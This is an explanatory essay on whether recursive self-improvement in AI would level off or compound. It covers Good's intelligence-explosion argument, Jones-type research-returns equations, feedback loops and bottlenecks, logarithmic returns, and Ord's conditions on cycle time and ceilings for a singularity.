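# Whether recursive self-improvement in AI would level off or keep compounding, and what evidence would tell

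## What recursive self-improvement is and the growth curves it could follow

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop their successors, which then contribute more, whether or not humans still take part. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and speed up the training of new models. Researchers disagree about whether the gains will shrink with each round until further rounds add almost nothing, or whether each improvement will keep bringing the next one sooner for a long time.

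### Good's argument and the later term

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes this forecast, along with Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

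The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. Its weak point is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good's premises imply that each machine can build a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first improvement adds half a unit of ability, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. Each machine is then better than the one that built it, but the total gain never exceeds one unit. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes up this thesis, and much of the later argument about RSI concerns some version of it.

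The phrase itself came later. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote of "recursive self-enhancement" in a "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising, and plausibly coining, "recursive self-improvement". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase took off on social media after the AI company Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), how much of the company's code its model Claude writes.

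People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for at least three things. A model can alter itself, for example by rewriting its scaffold (the program of tools and instructions around it) or working out how to fine-tune its own weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Computer scientists have long wanted to build software of this kind, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys its varieties. A model can also help build its successor, for example by finding a cheaper way to train it. And a laboratory can speed up because its staff hand over coding and experiments to models, without any model changing its own design.

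Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) estimates that redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, while improving the method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months. Ord also thinks it very unlikely that an unchanged model could take off by repeatedly rewriting its scaffold. As for whole laboratories, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not show how much better the next model will be.

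Definitions also differ on how much of the work AI must do. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and RSI has not begun under that definition. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fade. RSI is already under way under Ord's definition, so some disputes about whether it has started are only about what the term means.

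### The inputs to AI progress and two ways to measure it

Four inputs go into a new model. Researchers decide what to try. Compute, the processing power of specialised chips, goes partly into training the model and largely into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Data is the material a model learns from, whether people wrote it or other models generated it. Algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the methods of training it, determine how much capability the other inputs produce. AI can replace some of the researchers, so one model can help develop the next.

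Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 each year. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. They multiply it by a 1.5-fold gain in computing power per dollar and a 2.5-fold rise in spending on hardware, and round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Fast progress need not come from feedback, since companies can buy more chips whether or not their models help with research.

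Capability is harder to measure on a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Its statistical methods come from educational testing, which has long compared pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a good result on a hard test counts for more. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

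The other common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI system itself may finish much sooner. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

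Progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure, so a claim that capabilities "grow exponentially" means little unless it names one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have gained points on Elo, the usual chess rating, at a roughly constant rate. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially if one plots their odds of beating a fixed opponent. *General capability* notes that the ECI's intervals also depend on modelling assumptions, so equal gains in score need not mean equal gains in capability, just as the step from IQ 115 to 130 need not equal the step from 85 to 100.

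### Four curves

The table follows four kinds of growth over ten generations of AI, with invented numbers. Capability starts at 1 in every row.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading growth | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| S-curve | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 25.6 | 57.7 |
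| Super-exponential | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 27.9 | 128.9 | 711.7 |

In fading growth, each generation adds half as much as the one before. In exponential growth, each generation adds a constant percentage, here 50%. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, here from 50% to 60%, then 70% and so on. The S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling, here 20, and its 50% growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room left below it.

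After two generations, the S-curve, the exponential and the super-exponential are all between 2.2 and 2.4, so a measurement error of ten per cent would hide the difference. After ten, the highest is about forty times the S-curve. The S-curve's levelling off is also hard to see early, because each generation up to the eighth adds more than the one before, although percentage growth falls from the start. The table counts generations rather than months, so if the generation time (how long one turn of the loop takes) also shrinks, even the exponential row becomes super-exponential in calendar time.

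The return on each round determines which row applies. To show how sharp the dividing line can be, Yudkowsky describes the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

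Yudkowsky uses the same number, k, to sort opinions about AI, without arguing that AI resembles uranium. He calls the result a "fizzle" if k is well below one, "combustion" (a gradual quickening of growth) if k is slightly above one, and an "explosion" if k is far above one. Self-improvement would fizzle, for example, if its returns grew only as the logarithm of the work invested. Using logarithms to base ten, an AI that invested a million units of work would get back 6, and reinvesting those 6 would raise the return only to about 6.000003.

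Some super-exponential equations reach infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to get there. Similarly, "unbounded exponential" is shorthand for growth that keeps its pace over the range that matters to the speaker, since almost everyone expects some physical limit eventually. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before any singularity, producing an S-shaped curve.

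In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but argues that this doesn't show when growth will level off. Energy forecasters, for example, predicted year after year that new solar installations were about to level off, but they kept growing.

### Four questions in one dispute

The question "S-curve or exponential?" therefore combines four questions: whether progress accelerates, for how long, how fast, and at what level it stops. The answers can vary independently.

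Acceleration needs a strict definition because AI progress can speed up simply when companies buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because progress would still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's ability to find them.

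AI progress can also speed up, but only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will improve some parts of model training more than others, and some of those parts have little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, perfecting it can only double its efficiency. Alexander suggests that people who know nothing about the mechanism should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long as it already has. Under this rule, AI's present trend, counted from 2019, would last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending in less than two. Any solid knowledge of chips, data or research productivity should override this rule.

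The speed of improvement is separate from the shape of the growth curve. In 2001 Yudkowsky contrasted a "slow takeoff" of months or years with a "hard takeoff" of weeks or hours. But progress could be startlingly fast even without a takeoff. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of human-only progress into every year.

The height of the ceiling also matters, because an S-curve that flattens just above today's models is very different from one that flattens a millionfold higher. Ord lists possible limits ranging from gaps in the training data to the physics of computation, and warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence.

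Growth can therefore be explosive and still level off later. If the super-exponential row had a ceiling of 1,000, capability could still rise several hundredfold before flattening. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes self-improvement as this kind of S-curve. At the bottom the AIs are too weak to help much, at the top further improvements are too hard to find, and in between the process is "super-critical". Ord likewise expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, hold for a while at a faster exponential, and then level off. People mainly disagree about whether growth will start to level off soon or only after an enormous rise.

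The main camps differ on that point:

- Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), expects friction, such as human supervision and AI agents that repeat one another's ideas, to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.
- *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and places the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, in the past.
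- The economist Robin Hanson, in Yudkowsky's reconstruction, expects AI to shift the world economy gradually to a faster exponential, with a doubling time between a month and a year.
- Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the likeliest course is compounding gains while humans still set the direction of research.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an accelerating process folded in on itself gives "superexponential progress", and in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from the same debate, that it should either flatline or explode, with hardly any chance of a human pace in between.
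- Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

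## Economic models: when feedback outruns diminishing returns

Economics has a counterpart to the multiplication factor k that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear physics. Growth economists have long studied how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and most current models of RSI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. He wrote it for human researchers, but when AI systems replace them, it yields a threshold between progress that slows and progress that accelerates.

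### From human researchers to AI researchers

In the form that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, with a constant c added here to set the units, the equation is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the pace at which A improves. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results. Doubling the pace takes twice as many researchers at λ = 1 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

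The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × L^λ × A^(−β). With β = 1 and a fixed staff, this rate halves each time A doubles, so A grows by the same amount every year.

A laboratory can make up for this by hiring. To hold the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort pays for λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is r, the return to research. (The usual definition refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort ends up growing at the same rate.)

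Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. Research labour is then K × A, since doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting K × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = c × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a percentage growth rate of c × K^λ × A^(λ−β). Better algorithms now have two opposite effects: they add research labour, which contributes λ to the exponent, and they use up the easier ideas, which takes away β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows.

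Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds eight months however many doublings follow. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

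Substituting K × A for L implicitly assumes that gains in algorithmic efficiency, which refers to the compute needed for training, also reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. They need not, but Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates. It also counts any gain in capability as a "doubling" if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

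### Above and below the threshold

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The appendix to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* derives this rule. The table applies it to give doubling times in months, with β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 11th | Total for the first ten |
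|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 years |
| 0.8 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 48.0 | 20.2 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling is about 13% shorter than the last. Infinitely many doublings would take about 93 months in total, so the equation reaches infinity in under eight years, which is called a finite-time singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a general version: a quantity whose growth rate is at least proportional to its p-th power reaches infinity in finite time if p is above 1. In the equation above, p is 1 + λ − β.

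The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the individual values of λ and β determine how sharply. Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Forethought's central assumptions give the same r with much smaller exponents, 0.3 for AI labour and 0.25 for β. With these exponents, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. If the first doubling still took 12 months, the singularity would come after 29 years instead of eight, although Forethought's own simulations start with a far shorter first doubling.

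At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, but the doublings never stop. A is about a thousand times its starting value after 20 years and about a million times after a century. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not produce an S-curve. For A to level off, r has to keep falling. Forethought expects it to reach zero at the physical limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

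Progress can feel fast even when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

With a fixed stock of chips, progress stays steadily exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to exponential anyway, by adding barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

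But buying more chips can also produce exponential growth, even if r is below 1. If r is 0.8, a doubling of compute directly yields 0.8 of a doubling in algorithmic efficiency. The extra AI labour from that gain yields another 0.64, then 0.51, and so on, for a total of four doublings. As long as companies double their compute at regular intervals, efficiency will settle into exponential growth too. A steady exponential trend is therefore no evidence that r has reached 1. With r at 0.8, the trend would begin to slow once the chip supply stopped growing.

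### Adding up the loops

The Jones-type model has one kind of research labour and one route from better algorithms to faster research. Cunningham and colleagues generalise it by drawing AI progress as a network. Each arrow joins an input to an output, and its strength is an elasticity: the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops and compare the total with one.

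The threshold is one because percentage growth is the pace of improvement divided by A, the level already reached. When A rises by 1%, percentage growth goes up if the pace rises by more than 1% and down if it rises by less.

Their baseline network has two loops. In the first, the current level of A affects how easily researchers find further improvements. β captures this effect, and the loop's elasticity is 1 − β. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

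Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first loop has a strength of 0.4, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.25%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the total is 0.9, so progress slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.25 rises to 0.35, the core loop reaches 0.7 and the total reaches 1.1. Progress then accelerates, even without a new kind of AI or full automation.

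The same condition can be written as a requirement that the product of three terms exceed 1: the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and r. The simple rule that r must exceed 1 assumes that the two elasticities multiply to 1, as they would in a laboratory where doubling efficiency doubles the whole research effort. In a laboratory where a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, because people still do much of the work, r would have to exceed 2. Published estimates of r, which fall on both sides of 1, therefore cannot show on their own whether the condition holds.

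### Bottlenecks

Elasticities can change, so a total above one today may not stay above one next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of AI capability on algorithmic research to weaken if some other input fails to keep up. How much it weakens depends on whether AI labour can substitute for that input.

The input might be human judgement. Suppose AI did 90% of research work instantly, while the other 10% took people as long as before. Research would go ten times as fast, and better AI could speed it up further only by taking over some of that 10%. In a model by Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the equation, the gain from AI in any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

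Experiments are another possible bottleneck, since they need chips as well as ideas. Forethought uses a formula that gives labour and compute equal weight and lets one partly replace the other. Under this formula, each doubling of AI labour with a fixed stock of chips raises total research input by 41%. But if every AI researcher needs a fixed number of chips for experiments, extra researchers contribute nothing once all the chips are in use. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well labour and experimental compute substitute for each other, and they call it inconclusive.

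AI researchers can partly work around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also partly substitute for large ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. These arguments make it less likely that a shortage would stop progress completely, but it may still slow researchers down.

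Training compute could be a harder limit to overcome. The Jones-type model assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They give an extreme example in which A is algorithm quality, T is training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until the company buys more compute.

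In that example, a software-only feedback loop stalls however clever the AI researchers are. The problem may be smaller than the historical evidence suggests, though. Human researchers expected ever larger training runs, so they had reason to look for algorithms that suited those runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for different algorithms, but nobody knows how many of those exist.

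### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The core loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, not at nursing, management, or most of what the economy pays for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which is whatever helps with algorithmic research, from broad capability, which is whatever raises economic output. Only narrow capability enters the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

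Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to it, and on whether that share rises or falls as algorithms improve. The share could fall if broad skills need data that AI research does not produce. A company might then see its training costs fall sharply and its coding scores rise quickly while its models' usefulness elsewhere improved no faster than before.

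Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect the fastest gains in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, including parts of mathematics, most programming, and algorithm design. Such gains could still spread to other tasks. For instance, a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

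AI research is uneven in the same way, which can produce growth spurts that fade. A spurt can end because there is little room for improvement, as with chip-level code, or because one part of training gets cheaper while another still costs the same.

Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the second stage's compute cuts the total from 100 units to 75, a reduction of 25%. The next halving cuts the remaining total by 17%, and the one after that by 10%. However much AI improves the second stage, the total can't fall below 50 units, so overall efficiency can't more than double unless AI also learns to improve the first stage.

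At the start of such a spurt, the feedback can be strong enough to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so early measurements would look the same as those from the start of a long acceleration. Telling the two apart would require knowing which parts of the work AI was improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results take few resources to verify, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where testing takes more.

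### Feedback through money and chips

The models discussed so far treat compute as fixed or as growing for outside reasons. But more capable AI earns money, and the money buys chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

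Feedback loops that are too weak to produce accelerating growth alone can produce it together. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up algorithmic research by 0.5% and chip accumulation by 0.6%, while a 1% rise in the stock of chips speeds up chip accumulation by 0.5% and algorithmic research by 0.6%. If only one of the two grew, its percentage growth rate would fall, because each 1% rise would speed it up by only 0.5%. When both rise by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so both percentage growth rates increase.

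In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but whether it will is much of what people disagree about. The six-year figure also depends on calibrating the model to recent trends in AI progress.

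Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of full automation emphasizes automating production more than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making goods, including building more machines, economic growth would rise dramatically even without faster research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

The economic loop doesn't require the whole economy to grow. Cunningham and colleagues note that it already operates within individual AI companies, whose better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. But AI companies currently fund much of their spending with investors' money, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect. If they became less optimistic, the loop could weaken even if the technology didn't change.

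This kind of acceleration is not strictly self-sustaining, because it depends on growing compute. AI progress could speed up this way even if software feedback alone were too weak, but the effect would take longer because people have to build chip factories and power stations.

### The case for logarithmic returns

The models above all allow for diminishing returns, but fairly mild ones, where a given percentage rise in effort always produces some percentage improvement. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued in a January 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that returns might diminish much more sharply. He cited computer chess, where computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially for more than 30 years while the programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly.

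Felten reasoned that if designing machines is like playing chess, the pace of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. A 1% rise in intelligence would speed up research by only 0.14% once intelligence had reached a thousand on this scale, and by 0.07% at a million, so the elasticity would be far below the threshold of one. Felten's curve still never levels off, so his argument counts against an explosion but doesn't support an S-curve.

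Felten acknowledged that nobody can know whether machine design is like chess, but he thought it very plausible that it is, based on what he knew of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources. He put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

The chess record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ord points out, its straight line on the Elo scale becomes exponential growth if we measure winning odds instead. We can't tell from chess alone which scale better matches the ability to do research.

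A better reply uses algorithmic efficiency, which is a ratio of amounts of compute rather than a score. Doubling the efficiency of running a model lets a company run twice as many copies. That would double the supply of research labour even if each copy were no cleverer than before. Felten's conclusion could still hold, but only if the extra researchers duplicated one another's work very heavily (λ) or if new ideas became hard to find very quickly (β).

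Forethought gives some reasons why returns to research effort might follow a power law instead of a logarithm. A good idea in AI usually improves efficiency by a percentage, such as halving the cost of training, rather than by a fixed amount. In industries from aerospace to solar panels, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In AI, efficiency, the number of researchers and their funding have all grown roughly exponentially. If efficiency rose only with the logarithm of research effort, it would have grown linearly over the same period.

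This last point counts against the simplest form of Felten's argument. But returns could still worsen, and because compute grew throughout the period, researchers may have been finding easy improvements at each new scale of training. Forethought calls most of the support for its formula speculative or indirect, and lists the formula among the places where a mistake could overturn its analysis.

### Can one number stand for intelligence?

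All these models reduce an AI system's abilities to one or two numbers. Forethought says it treats capability as an abstract scalar, a single number for how good a system is at AI research. But research takes several skills, including coding, choosing experiments and noticing when a result is wrong. A system can improve at one without improving at the others, so "a 1% increase in capability" may not mean anything.

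Cunningham and colleagues have a partial answer. In the core loop, better algorithms raise capability and greater capability speeds up research, so the choice of capability scale cancels out. Squaring every capability score would make capability seem to respond twice as strongly to better algorithms, but research would seem to respond half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two responses would stay the same. They add that researchers may be able to measure these responses without first having a theory of intelligence.

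The cancellation does not work for every model. Jafari and colleagues write their condition in terms of capability alone, and the choice of scale can change the result. They fix a unit by convention and list the choice of capability metric as a limitation of their framework.

Even the network model requires the capability that algorithms improve to be the same one that research needs. Suppose better algorithms mainly improve coding, while research is limited by judgement about which experiments to run. Multiplying the gain in coding by the value of better judgement would then produce a strong feedback loop in the model when the real one was weak. Splitting capability into more parts would help, but each part would need its own measurements, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet combined their model of narrow and broad skills with their model of growth spurts.

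## Cycle time and ceilings: why growth can accelerate and still level off

The Jones-type equation treats progress as continuous, so a gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to the research workforce immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a better model before that model can help with the next one. Ord examines this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, using the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps, which are usually too short to hear. In AI research the steps can last months or years, and their length determines whether a singularity is possible.

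### Two conditions for a singularity

Let A_n be capability after n rounds of improvement, and let T_n be the generation time of the nth round. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

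- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- A_n eventually passes every finite level. This is the boundlessness condition.

If the sum of the round times is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability is still finite on that date. If A_n has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds cannot take capability past it. If the sum is finite and A_n has no upper bound, all the rounds finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

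Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first. The rounds get ever shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies capability by 2^A. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to capability. All the rounds together then take about 100 times as long as the first, and the gains still add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

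A shrinking doubling time or a rising growth rate therefore doesn't guarantee a singularity, in which capability would become infinite in a finite time. If each round takes three months and successive rounds bring one, two, four, eight and so on doublings, the doubling time falls from three months to 11 days by the fourth round and keeps falling, but capability remains finite. Ord calculates that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% and so on would produce a curve of about e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but has no singularity.

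Continuous equations can also produce growth between exponential growth and a singularity. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, the exponent of A grows exponentially, but A stays finite. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Such cases fall in a narrow band in continuous models, but they become the normal form of super-exponential growth once Ord adds a minimum length for each round.

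### Solomonoff's doublings and a floor under the cycle

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) described a hypothetical loop that meets both conditions, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years.

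The roboticist Hans Moravec later studied a continuous version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, with V = e^t. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V² and V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With an initial doubling time of two years, V would become infinite after about 2.9 years. Solomonoff's version takes four years because the speed increases only after each full doubling.

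*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, although it comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1, at t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. Moravec also found that computer speed need not grow exponentially from one generation to the next. A singularity still occurs if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

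All these models require the time per round to go to zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing without limit. Rounds could even get longer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that the cost of validating new systems may rise.

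The table puts a floor of three months under Solomonoff's cycle. Times are in months.

| Doubling | Time without a floor | Total | Time with a floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 6th | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 47.95 | 3 | 63 |

At 48 months, when speed in the original model becomes infinite, speed with the floor has risen 32-fold. It then doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. This final growth rate depends heavily on the floor. It would be about 4,100-fold a year with a floor of one month, and fourfold with a floor of six months.

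The floor produces an exponential here only because each round brings exactly one doubling. If later rounds bring more, growth stays super-exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the Jones-type equation, so that new AI labour arrives late while ideas immediately get harder to find. It proves that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. But with r at about 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Once that pattern had set in, software a thousand times as efficient as today's would be a million times as efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4. A minimum cycle time therefore rules out a singularity but doesn't guarantee a manageable pace, which also depends on how much each round adds.

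The proof by Li and colleagues also assumes that all feedback is delayed. Some improvements, such as a better scaffold for a model already running, could feed back almost at once. Ord doubts that such fast loops could get far alone, but this is his judgement rather than a measured result.

### Ord's four phases

Ord combines a minimum cycle time with a ceiling on capability and gets a curve with four phases. They are easiest to follow with Solomonoff's numbers, a three-month floor and a ceiling about a million times above the starting level:

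- Human-speed exponential: people do the research, and capability doubles every two years.
- Acceleration: AI does more and more of the work, and the doubling time falls from two years to three months. Growth is super-exponential in this phase.
- Machine-speed exponential: the cycle can't get any shorter, so capability keeps doubling every three months.
- Plateau: capability gets close to the ceiling, each round adds less, and the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

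Twenty doublings make a factor of about a million. With the floor they take seven years and nine months, compared with 40 years at the human pace, although growth would slow before reaching the ceiling. Someone who saw only the second phase could correctly fit a super-exponential to it, and someone who saw only the third could correctly fit an exponential.

The phases depend on two assumptions that Ord finds plausible but does not derive. One is that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. The other is that the cycle reaches its minimum length long before capability reaches its ceiling. If the ceiling in this example were only 16 times the starting level, capability would reach it just as the cycle got down to three months, and there would be no machine-speed phase.

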